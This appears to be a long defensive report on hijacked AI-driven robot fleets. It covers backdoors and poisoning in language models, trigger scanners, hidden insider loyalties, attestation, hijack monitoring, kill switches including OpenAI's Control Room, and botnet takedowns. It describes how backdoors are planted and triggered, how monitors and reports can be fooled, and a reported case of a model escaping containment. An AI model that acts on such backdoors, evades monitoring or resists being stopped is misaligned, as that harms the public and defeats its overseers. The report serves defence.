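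Some physical actions leave no time for approval. A robot about to hit a pedestrian can't wait for an answer from the control room, so the limits on its speed and its distance from people belong in a separate controller that the language model can't adjust.

When a request reaches a person, the screen should show the camera picture, the robot's position and the original order. A model that has taken hostile text as its instructions may write a misleading explanation of why the lid should open, and a person who sees only that explanation is unlikely to notice that it is misleading.

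## Checking a model for planted behaviour before release

Signed prompts and narrow permissions work best when the model is sound. If a model learned in training to behave differently when given a certain input, an attacker can trigger that behaviour without changing any stored text. A signature on the weights doesn't reveal such behaviour, so the company has to examine the model before signing it.

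A model with a backdoor follows one rule for ordinary inputs and another for inputs that contain the trigger:

p(y | x) = p_attacker(y | x) if x contains the trigger
p(y | x) = p_normal(y | x) otherwise

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model produces output y when given input x. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines backdoors in language models this way. The attacker wants the behaviour in the top line to occur reliably and the behaviour in the bottom line to look like a clean model's, since ordinary tests measure only the bottom line.

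The trigger can be a phrase, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) also lists dates, places, combinations of topics, the presence of a particular tool, and circumstances that build up over a conversation. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), the trigger is a rare sequence of the robot's own actions, which a normal test drive is unlikely to include. That attack puts the hidden rule in the system prompt, but an attacker could presumably train a similar rule into the weights.

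### Ways into the weights

An attacker can poison the data a model first learns from, or the smaller set of examples a company later uses to fine-tune it for a job. A supplier can deliver a model that already has a backdoor. A fleet that learns from its own robots' experience can also take in poisoned data from a hijacked robot.

Matsuoka points out that the original developer has unusually broad power to plant a backdoor because it controls the training, the tests and the records. But anyone who later adapts, merges or compresses the model can plant one too. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) describe how a backdoor could reach robots through adapters, small add-on files that adjust a large model for a particular task. An attacker poisons the fine-tuning data, then shares the resulting adapter in a public repository.

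Planted behaviour predates today's language models. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained an image classifier to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a small sticker on it. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), researchers later used writing styles and sentence structures as triggers, then moved on to models that write text and code.

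### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need more poisoned documents to affect a bigger model, because bigger models train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

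Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

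The team also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

The figure of 250 probably doesn't apply directly to robots. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and driving to a thief's address might take more examples or fewer. But the experiments weaken the hope that a large amount of clean data will cancel the effect of a small amount of poisoned data.

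### Learning pooled from the fleet

Suppose each of the 10,000 delivery robots uploads 100 recordings a day for training, or a million in total. If 250 poisoned recordings were enough, one stolen robot could supply them in two and a half days. If the company limited each robot to five recordings per training set, the attacker would need 50 robots. But the limit would also reduce how much the other robots learn from one on an unusually difficult route.

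Some fleets use federated learning, in which each robot trains its own copy of the model on its own recordings and sends the server only the changes to the model's weights, which the server averages. Keeping the recordings on the robots protects the privacy of the people in them, but it also prevents the company from inspecting the data.

Early backdoors in federated learning tended to fade once the attacker stopped sending poisoned changes. In *Neurotoxin* (2022), Zhengming Zhang and colleagues made backdoors last about twice as long by targeting weights that other participants' changes hardly affect. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) is a similar attempt to make backdoors last in robot models that a buyer fine-tunes.

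The server should at least cap the size of the change it accepts from any one robot. Without a cap, one robot could send a change so large that it outweighs the changes from the other 9,999. A cap doesn't stop an attacker who sends small poisoned changes for months, so the company still has to test the combined model before each release.

### The Binghamton robot arm

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University showed that a backdoor can change what physical robots do. The robots they studied request plans of action from a large language model on a central server. Each robot has a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that adapts the central model to the robot's job. The researchers planted the backdoor in the soft prompt and left the central model unchanged.

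The attack was tested on seven language models, with two triggers for each. When the request contained a trigger, the attack succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, the planners' accuracy was at least 99.4%. With 20 triggers in one planner, the least reliable trigger worked 98% of the time.

The poisoned planners also completed ordinary household tasks in a simulator about as often as clean ones. For one Llama model, the average success rate was 70.7% with the backdoor and 68.8% without it. Its results on individual tasks rose or fell by more than 30 percentage points, so a tester who noticed one bad result could easily have dismissed it as noise.

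In a laboratory demonstration, researchers asked a robot arm to serve an apple and included a trigger in the request. The arm picked up a toy knife and cut a toy hand.

In November, Van Wonderen (2026) reported the work in *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, warned that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and might use one from a third party. In the paper, the central model stayed clean, although the news report describes the language model as hacked. An assessor who examined only the central model would have missed the backdoor, so every adapter and soft prompt needs the same checks as the main weights.

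The group has also built a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), that doesn't require finding the trigger. A second, trusted language model judges whether a robot's plan is harmful. When it read whole plans, it caught between 51% and 96% of the harmful ones, depending on the judging model. Judging one step at a time helped the weaker models but made some of the better ones raise more false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 93% to 69%.

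The judges had the most trouble with plans that made the robot throw away something important, such as keys. This is a bad sign for delivery companies, because handing a parcel to the wrong person also looks harmless unless the judge knows whose parcel it is.

### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose that a trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a billion, and the company tests its model on a million random inputs. The chance that the trigger appears at least once is

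1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%.

The company would therefore miss the backdoor 99.9% of the time. The table shows how the miss rate changes with the trigger's frequency. Its last column assumes that each of the 10,000 robots makes 1,000 decisions a day.

| How often the trigger occurs | Chance of seeing it in a million tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance | How often the fleet meets it by accident |
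|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Almost 100% | 30,000 | 1,000 times a day |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 3 million | 10 times a day |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 300 million | Every 10 days |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 3 billion | Every 100 days |

A thousand computers, each running one test a second, would take about 35 days to run three billion tests. That might be affordable, but an attacker can easily choose a rarer trigger. If a model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) from a set of 32,000, there are about a billion possible pairs of tokens and over 10²² possible sequences of five.

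The attacker can present the trigger at any time, however rare it is in normal use. A large fleet may also set off the backdoor by accident long after testing has ended, so the company should investigate even a single unexplained incident that it can't reproduce.

### What an assessor can do instead

The easiest check is to trace the model's origin. The assessor lists who trained the base model and on what data, who fine-tuned it, which adapters it uses and who compressed it for the robot's computer. Hashes can confirm that each file is the one its supplier released. A complete record narrows down who could have planted a behaviour, but an honest developer may have trained on poisoned web pages without knowing it.

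An assessor with access to both the base model and the fine-tuned version can compare them. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) does this for poisoning that affects every request of a certain type, such as writing a line of dialogue, without a trigger phrase. It first finds the three types of task, out of 141, on which the two models' predictions differ most. It then looks for wording that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appears in the base model's, and raises an alarm if the wording appears in at least 60% of answers.

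They tested the method on 216 poisoned models and reported few false alarms on clean ones. It detected strong attacks better than weak ones, as the 60% threshold would suggest. The method needs a clean base model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. If the base model has the same backdoor, the comparison may show no difference.

Searching for the trigger directly doesn't require a second model. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that exploits the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data. Models with backdoors memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

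1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different settings.
2. It picks out fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. It ranks these fragments by how much they disturb the model's internal activity and its answers.
4. It adds the ten highest-ranked fragments to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

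The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It didn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of one was often enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

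The conditions for using the scanner are a bigger problem for a robot fleet. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model that a supplier offers only over the internet. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the team hadn't tried it on multimodal models, which take in images or sound as well as text and which many robots use. Sun and colleagues point out that methods for reconstructing a trigger assume it is a word or sequence of words, so they don't directly apply to poisoning that has no trigger phrase. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that spreading a backdoor over many triggers would also weaken this kind of detection, but they leave defences to future work.

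A trigger is harder to search for when it is a situation rather than a phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the assessor already knew the harmful action and was looking for its trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

False alarms matter more when a company screens many files. *TokenScanner* (2026) tries every token in the vocabulary to find backdoors in adapters for image generators. It detected 96.6% of them, with a false-alarm rate of about 11%. If one adapter in 1,000 were poisoned, a company that screened 1,000 would get about 110 false alarms and probably one correct one. The scan is useful for deciding which files to examine more closely, but an alarm alone would be poor grounds for accusing a supplier.

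An assessor can also examine the model's internal activity. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) took a public model they assumed was clean and trained it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts were very unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitator was unlikely to learn the backdoor. On new prompts, the two models' internal activity differed most when the prompt contained the trigger or resembled it.

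For eight models with backdoors, the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored the top ten groups. A perfect list would score 1 and a random one about 0.01 or 0.02. Their lists scored between 0.30 and 0.74, which would give an assessor good leads on where to look. But they had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That may be true of chat prompts but seems less certain for street scenes.

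Results look even better when researchers know the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), signals inside the model separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, these signals did not necessarily control the model's response, so blocking them might not disable the backdoor.

The delivery company should trace every file's origin, compare each new model with the previous release, and run a trigger scanner when it has the model's weights. A clean result should make the company more confident, but not enough to give the model tools it doesn't need.

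### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better tools can't find every planted backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their attacker trains the model, as a contractor might when building a loan classifier for a bank. The attacker keeps a secret key, which lets them slightly alter any loan application so that the classifier approves it.

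"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. For every test that runs in a feasible amount of time,

|P(alarm | model has the backdoor) − P(alarm | model is clean)| ≈ 0.

A test that catches 90% of these backdoors must therefore also flag about 90% of clean models, which makes it useless.

The proof covers two situations. In the first, the assessor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The attacker can then add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The altered classifier checks each input for a valid digital signature and gives the attacker's chosen answer if there is one. Finding even one input that exposes the change would be as hard as forging a signature.

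If the assessor also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple models, including one type of network with a single hidden layer. In these models, the attacker uses the correct data and training method but alters the random numbers that training starts from. To tell the altered numbers from unaltered ones, an assessor would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve.

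The theorem doesn't show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. Someone who only puts poisoned documents on the web doesn't control the random numbers or write the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought data poisoning would probably leave detectable signs. Their proof for an assessor with full access also doesn't cover the large language models that plan robots' actions.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if poisoned labels can teach a model the trigger, a defender can learn it too. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor using 1,000 examples, each labelled by whether it contains the trigger. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger about as well as the attacker's does. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked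 for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a defender.

Before release, however, the company usually has no examples of the trigger, so Kaneko's result is more useful after an attack, when investigators have recordings of it. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly.

A customer that doesn't trust its supplier has to check the training as well as the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed method. They acknowledge that this suits a supplier who only rents out computing power. It is much harder to apply when the supplier also designs the training, which is often why a customer hires one.

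### An insider's hidden loyalty

The person who tampers with a model's training may also work for its maker. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that the leaders of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to them. One of their examples is a military robot that passes its security tests and later helps carry out a coup.

A hidden loyalty would be broader than the backdoors in most experiments, because any good opportunity to serve a particular person would trigger it and the model's response would depend on the circumstances. A scanner that looks for a memorised phrase would probably miss it. A senior insider who planted one might also control the tests and the training records.

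The best reply is that such a loyalty is much harder to plant than a phrase that produces gibberish. The insider can't write a training example for every future opportunity, so a behaviour trained too narrowly may fail when an opportunity takes an unexpected form. Training it too broadly makes it more likely to show up in ordinary tests. The insider would also have to test the loyalty in secret, and the extra data and computing time leave traces that colleagues could find. The public record gives this reply some support, as Matsuoka found no documented case, up to 5 August 2026, in which hidden behaviour spread through many AI agents and then caused coordinated destruction.

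That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful hidden loyalty would not have been discovered yet. The argument that colleagues would notice is fairly convincing where many people handle the data and review the training, but not where one person can start a training run, edit its records and approve the result. If AI systems take over more of that work, fewer people will be able to notice.

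The delivery company can strengthen the reply by dividing these powers among three people. One should choose the training data, another should start the run and a third should sign the weights, with logs that none of them can edit. An outside assessor should also see the weights and the training records, because Goldwasser and colleagues' proof is strongest when the assessor can only query the model.

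## Noticing a hijack and stopping the machines

Tests before release will miss some planted behaviour, and a hijacker may get in by a route that nobody tested, so the company also has to watch its robots at work and be able to stop them.

A hijacked robot's own status reports are of little use for detecting the hijack, because the program that reports its position, speed and errors usually runs on the same computer as the program that drives it. A hijacker with root access can change both, so a robot on its way to a thief's garage can report that it is waiting at a customer's door. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010, also falsified reports by recording readings from normal operation and playing them back to the operators during the attack.

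Status reports still catch accidents and careless attackers. To catch a careful one, the company needs evidence that the robot's main software can't rewrite.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation gets such evidence from a protected chip, a small separate processor that keeps its secrets from the robot's main software. It works roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the chip creates a private key that never leaves it. The company records the matching public key.
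2. When the robot starts, a small program that nobody can alter computes a hash of the next program and gives it to the chip. Only then does it run that program, which does the same for the one after it. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The chip folds each measurement into a running value: new value = hash(old value, measurement). Software can add a measurement, but it can't remove one without restarting the robot.
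4. The company's verification server sends the robot a random number.
5. The chip signs the random number together with the running value.
6. The server checks the signature and the random number, then compares the value with those of approved releases.
7. If everything matches, the server lets the robot receive orders. If not, it withholds them and alerts an engineer.

A tampered program can't hide the tampering, because the program that ran before it has already recorded its hash. The random number stops a hijacked robot from resending an earlier good result.

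The same method can cover model weights and the system prompt if the program that loads them hashes them first. In August, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation* that AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two other organisations had developed a shared format for evidence of what software agents are running.

### What attestation can't show

Like a valid signature, a passing attestation result doesn't show that the approved software is harmless. The altered SolarWinds release would have passed, and so would a model with a backdoor. Software with accidental flaws can pass too. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. For 18 years, a server could have run an approved version, passed attestation and still had the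 flaw. The fix could take months to reach machines in use.

The measurements also cover only what the robot loaded, so they stay the same if a hijacker takes over a program that is already running. Attestation doesn't cover live commands either, so a robot with unmodified software will pass while it carries out orders from a captured server.

The checking hardware can also have flaws. Caliptra is an open-source design for the part of a chip that handles measurements. The specification from CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, says the rest of the chip must send Caliptra measurements of its start-up code and settings, which Caliptra stores and reports. NCC Group (2023), a security firm that audited the design for Microsoft, described it as intended for data-centre chips, so a robot company would be more likely to find it in its servers than in its robots.

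Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) describes tests of AI models on logic bugs, in which software breaks one of its own implicit rules, often without crashing. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the tests found a previously unknown flaw in Caliptra, which now has a patch. The models are improving quickly at finding such bugs. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one of 21 known bugs from source code alone, while Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 15. Attackers can search the same public code with similar models, so patches for security chips are urgent too.

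OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) records a Caliptra flaw from August, which may or may not be the same one. Caliptra checked new firmware and then loaded it, but didn't make sure the firmware was in protected memory, so an attacker could alter it between the two steps. Attestation still reported the hash of the version Caliptra had checked. The attacker first needed control of other firmware on the same chip, and the record rates the severity as medium, at 5.7 out of 10. That seems fair for one server, but a false pass does extra damage in a fleet because it leads investigators to look elsewhere.

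Physical access weakens the evidence further. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack on protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker has to control the server and insert a device between the processor and its memory. The device then supplies old encrypted data as if it were current. Few people could do this in a guarded data centre, but a robot left on a pavement overnight is unguarded. The robot probably uses different chips, though.

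### Evidence from outside the robot

Server logs are good for catching a caller who reaches too many machines. At DJI, someone using one customer's credential was receiving messages from about 7,000 vacuums. A rule that flagged any customer credential in contact with more than ten machines would probably have caught this within a minute or so. But a hijacker who controls the server can edit its logs, so the server should immediately copy each entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries and never changes old ones. Logs also miss attacks over Bluetooth.

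Network traffic shows which addresses a robot contacts. A delivery robot may need only five or six, and the mobile carrier can report contact with any other address without relying on the robot's software. This should expose a robot that takes orders from an attacker's own server. It is much less useful when the attacker has captured the company's control network, because the orders then come from the usual address.

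Movement is harder to fake, since a stolen robot has to travel. The company could fit each robot with a tracker that has its own battery and SIM card, and compare the tracker's position with the one the robot reports. Tall buildings can cause large GPS errors, so a sensible rule might raise an alarm only if the positions are 100 metres apart for three minutes. The depot's chargers provide a cheaper check. If a robot reports 10 kilometres of driving but needs enough electricity for 15, either its battery is failing or its report is wrong. Neither check would detect a robot that goes to the correct address but opens its lid for someone other than the customer.

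### How many alarms are real

Suppose the company combines these sources into one monitoring system. Each day it detects 90% of hijacked robots and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If an attacker has hijacked 5 of the 10,000 robots, the company should expect

true alerts = 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

false alerts = 9,995 × 0.001 ≈ 10

share of alerts that are real = 4.5 / (4.5 + 10) ≈ 31%.

Even if a system correctly clears 99.9% of clean robots, an alert from it is more likely to be false than true, because clean robots far outnumber hijacked ones. The table varies one assumption at a time.

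| Situation | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hijacked, 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 99% detection | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 0.01% false alarms | 4.5 | 1 | 82% |
| 500 hijacked | 450 | 9.5 | 98% |
| None hijacked | 0 | 10 | 0% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection. Even the 31% is too optimistic, because it applies only to a day when someone has hijacked robots. On all other days every alert is false, and there are about 10 a day, or 3,650 a year. As with the text filter, staff may get used to dismissing them and then not react on a day with 15.

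A second check on the flagged robots can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose it also detects 90% of hijacked robots and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would then confirm about 4 of the 4.5 true alerts but only 0.1 of the 10 false ones, so roughly 98% of the remaining alerts would be real. This assumes that the two checks fail for unrelated reasons. If tall buildings cause errors in both the tracker and the robot's own GPS, the second check helps much less.

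The pattern of alerts is also informative, since alerts from a hijack are often less scattered than false alarms should be. Each of the 20 cities should have a false alert every two days on average. Five or more in one city on one day would happen by chance about once in 290 days across the whole fleet, so a group like that deserves attention even if each alert looks weak, though a snowstorm could also cause one.

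How sure the company needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Being 31% sure is enough if it holds each flagged robot at the kerb and spends 15 minutes checking it, because 14 or 15 alerts take less than four hours of staff time, but it would be a poor reason to stop all 10,000 robots.

### Four ways to stop a fleet

The table compares four methods for the delivery fleet. The time for the switch assumes ten staff in each city, who need ten minutes per robot.

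| Method | Time to stop the fleet | What can defeat it | How someone could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast command | Seconds, for connected robots | Control of the server or the robot's software | Stop every robot from one captured account |
| Expiring permission | Up to 10 minutes | A stolen signing key, or software that skips the check | Block renewals and wait |
| Separate radio channel | Seconds, for robots in range | Jamming | Stop every robot in range with a stolen key |
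| Physical switch | About 8 hours | Distance, or a switch that only sends a request to software | Press it, one robot at a time |

A broadcast stop command is the cheapest way to stop the machines, and every fleet should have one. But the hijacker may have captured the control network that carries the command, hijacked software can ignore it, and wireless messages can get lost.

Robots can be designed to stop unless they have current permission to operate. Each robot holds a signed permit that lasts, say, ten minutes, and it asks for a new one every minute. To stop a robot, the company stops renewing its permit. No stop order has to reach the robot, so a hijacker can't keep it running by blocking messages. The verification server can also require a fresh attestation before each renewal.

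For this to work, a separate server has to sign the permits, because someone who captured the fleet-control server could otherwise keep renewing them. The check also has to run in the motor controller, with its own clock, so that someone with root access to the main computer can't switch it off.

Shorter permits limit how far a hijacked robot can travel, but they cause more false stops. At a walking pace of 6 kilometres an hour, a robot could travel a kilometre on a ten-minute permit and 200 metres on a two-minute one. If each robot lost its connection for two minutes once a day and for ten minutes once a month, the fleet would have 10,000 false stops a day with two-minute permits and about 330 with ten-minute ones. These outage rates are invented, and a company should measure its own before choosing a permit length. It also needs a backup for the permit server, because the whole fleet would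 stop if the server failed.

A separate radio channel for stopping the machines needs its own receiver, which is wired to the motor controller and accepts only stop messages. The company should sign and number each message, or an attacker could record a genuine one and replay it. Covering 20 cities with transmitters is expensive, so this method suits a warehouse or port better than a delivery company.

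A physical switch is the most dependable way to stop a machine if it cuts power to the motors directly. Software could probably override Yarbo's emergency stop, since Makris said he could cancel it remotely.

### Machines that can't simply stop

A robot vacuum that stops in the middle of a carpet is a nuisance at worst. For most other machines, the danger of stopping depends on where they are. A delivery robot can stop fairly safely on a pavement, but not halfway across a road.

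A car on a motorway can cause a crash by stopping in its lane, so engineers plan for a "minimal risk condition", such as parking on the hard shoulder. Stopping a whole fleet also blocks roads. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis, which had not been hijacked, stopped at junctions and added to the congestion.

Stopping a drone's motors in flight makes it fall. From a height of 100 metres, it would hit the ground in about 4.5 seconds at roughly 160 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. Drones that lose contact with their operator usually hover, land or fly home instead. But the home location is a stored setting, so a hijacker who has changed it can use this safety routine to collect the drone.

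Pulling over and landing both require working sensors and steering, so a hijacker with root access may be able to control these maneuvers too. A maker could put a simple landing routine in a separate controller fairly cheaply, but pulling a car over would require something close to a second driving system. If an attacker is steering a car at people, even an abrupt stop is better than none. If the company only suspects a hijack, it should usually let cars finish crossing any junction they are in and then park.

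### How an operator can lose the stop button

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged robot dog from Ghost Robotics. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), a July advisory, lists three serious flaws linked to version 5.5.0 of the robot's app.

One flaw was an administration panel that required no login, so anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch through the cameras, drive the robot or trigger its emergency stop. Another let someone with a modified app join an operator's session unnoticed.

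In the third, the operator and the robot had no cryptographic way to check who had sent a message or whether anyone had changed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-12991 Detail* (2026) says that, as a result, an attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator, take over the communications and prevent the operator from regaining control. INCIBE rated this flaw at 8.7 out of 10.

An operator in that position can keep sending stop commands, but the attacker can block them. A signed, expiring permit would still stop the robot. The attacker could pass on genuine permits but couldn't forge new ones, so the robot would halt within minutes of the operator asking the permit server to stop renewing them.

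The attacker has to be on the same local network, which limits the threat to one site at a time. INCIBE's advisory listed no known exploitation and no fix, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found that it still listed no fix in early December.

### Who else could use a remote stop

With a remote stop, staff can end an attack in seconds, when doing so by hand would take them a full working day. But anyone who captures the remote stop can use it to disable the whole fleet.

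The case for a stop function seems stronger for driverless robots than for vehicles with a driver, who can already brake. Someone who has captured the ordinary commands can already halt every robot by ordering it to stay where it is, so the stop function adds little to that person's power. It does create another key that could be stolen, which is a reason to keep that key separate and to make a stop easy to reverse on site.

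In 2025, Ruter, a large Norwegian public transport operator, tested two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. The tests took place in an isolated mountain environment, according to Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests*. Fortune (2025) reported that Yutong had access to its bus's control systems for software updates and diagnostics, and that the test showed the maker could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter was more cautious: "In theory, this could be exploited to affect the bus."

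The access included battery and power management, according to ScandAsia, and Ruter found no evidence that anyone had misused it. The cameras were not connected to the internet. OECD's *European Governments Investigate Remote Control Risks in Chinese AI-Enabled Electric Buses* (2025) also records investigations in several countries but no harm. According to *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research school RSIS, Ruter concluded that the buses posed a national security risk, but that claim goes well beyond that quotation.

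Yutong rejected the allegation, saying in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. The claim about vehicle control conflicts with Ruter's finding about the power systems. They may disagree partly because Yutong is describing what it does, while Ruter is describing what the connection would allow. An approval rule protects the operator against a hijacker at the maker only if the bus itself enforces the rule.

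The access that worried Ruter was for maintenance, so an operator that wants no remote off switch in its vehicles has to examine every connection that reaches the battery or motor, whatever its official purpose.

Bus-News reported that Ruter could cut a bus's connection by removing its SIM card. OECD's *Security Flaw in Chinese-Made Electric Buses Raises Remote Control Risks in Norway* (2025) lists a German headline saying that 850 buses in Norway are affected. If each removal took ten minutes, removing all the cards would take about 142 hours, and the buses would also lose remote updates and diagnostics. Ruter's longer-term plans seem better. It was exploring a firewall under local control and introducing stricter security requirements for future purchases. ScandAsia reports that the buses' critical systems are only loosely integrated, so updates can be inspected before they are installed.

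### Stopping software agents

Software agents are easier to stop when they run on a provider's model, because they need the provider's servers for every decision. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious enough problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because servers briefly store a recent permission instead of checking again for every request. OpenAI is trying to shorten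 this delay further.

If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers. That is a safe default for research, where an outage only delays work, but a company whose agents direct ambulances might choose differently. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for taking a model offline.

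A stop function also needs regular testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported in September that an earlier kill switch at OpenAI had failed.

The 35 seconds start when a person or the monitoring system decides to act, so they don't include the time taken to notice the problem. An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions in those 35 seconds, and 10,000 such agents could take 70,000. Some of those actions may also have effects that continue after the halt. If an agent has started an ordinary program on another computer, that program can keep running without further output from the model, so the operator has to end it separately and revoke any credentials it holds.

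## Cutting off the attacker and cleaning the machines

Before a company puts a hijacked fleet of robots back to work, it has to cut the channel through which the attacker sends orders and remove whatever the attacker installed. If it only cuts the channel, the attacker's program stays on the robots and will take orders again if anyone restores the connection. The company also has to fix the flaw the attacker used, or the attacker can infect the cleaned robots again.

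The best evidence on cutting off attackers and cleaning machines comes from botnets of ordinary computers, cameras and routers. Cutting the control channel doesn't clean the machines, though news reports often treat the problem as solved once the channel is cut. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reported the end of Sality, which had infected more than 11 million devices since 2003. But *Peer Pressure* (2026), by CrowdStrike, the security company that did much of the technical work, warns that malware already on the computers remains active and that their owners should remove it.

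### How attackers reach their machines, and how to stop them

When a botnet depends on one central server, the authorities can seize that server or have the domain name that the infected machines look up transferred to a defender. The defender can then point the name at their own server, called a sinkhole. Infected machines connect to the sinkhole, which sends no orders but records their internet addresses, so the defender can count them and try to warn the owners.

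An attacker who loses one host may move to another. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) recounts that spam fell by about two-thirds after the shutdown of McColo, a hosting company that served several botnets, but climbed back to its usual level as the botnets found other hosts. The criminals behind another botnet, Mariposa, instead bribed a company that registers domain names to give theirs back.

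Conficker, a Windows worm from 2008, made its control domains harder to seize by changing them every day. Each infected computer used the same formula to generate a daily list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. The attackers also knew the formula and had to register only one of those names to reach the whole botnet. Defenders worked out the formula and registered or blocked all 250. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that the attackers then released a version that generated 50,000 names a day across 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com). Blocking 99.99% of those would still have left five names open every day, and some national registries wouldn't block any without a court order. The defenders did well on the whole, but small errors on two occasions in March 2009 let the attackers update part of the botnet.

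Infected machines in Sality's peer-to-peer network passed orders to each other, so there was no central server to seize. Each machine kept a list of others and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. Sality accepted any machine that gave the right replies, so CrowdStrike could join the network and replace the genuine entries on the lists with its own sinkholes. On 31 August 2026 this cut off more than 15,000 machines. CrowdStrike couldn't contact most infected machines because they were behind firewalls, so it had to wait for them to connect. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* adds that the operator is still at large and might try to rebuild.

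| How the machines get orders | Usual response | How the attacker can recover |
|---|---|---|
| From one server | Seize it, or redirect its domain name to a sinkhole | Set up another server that the machines can find |
| From domain names that change daily | Work out the names in advance and block them all | Register one name that the defenders missed |
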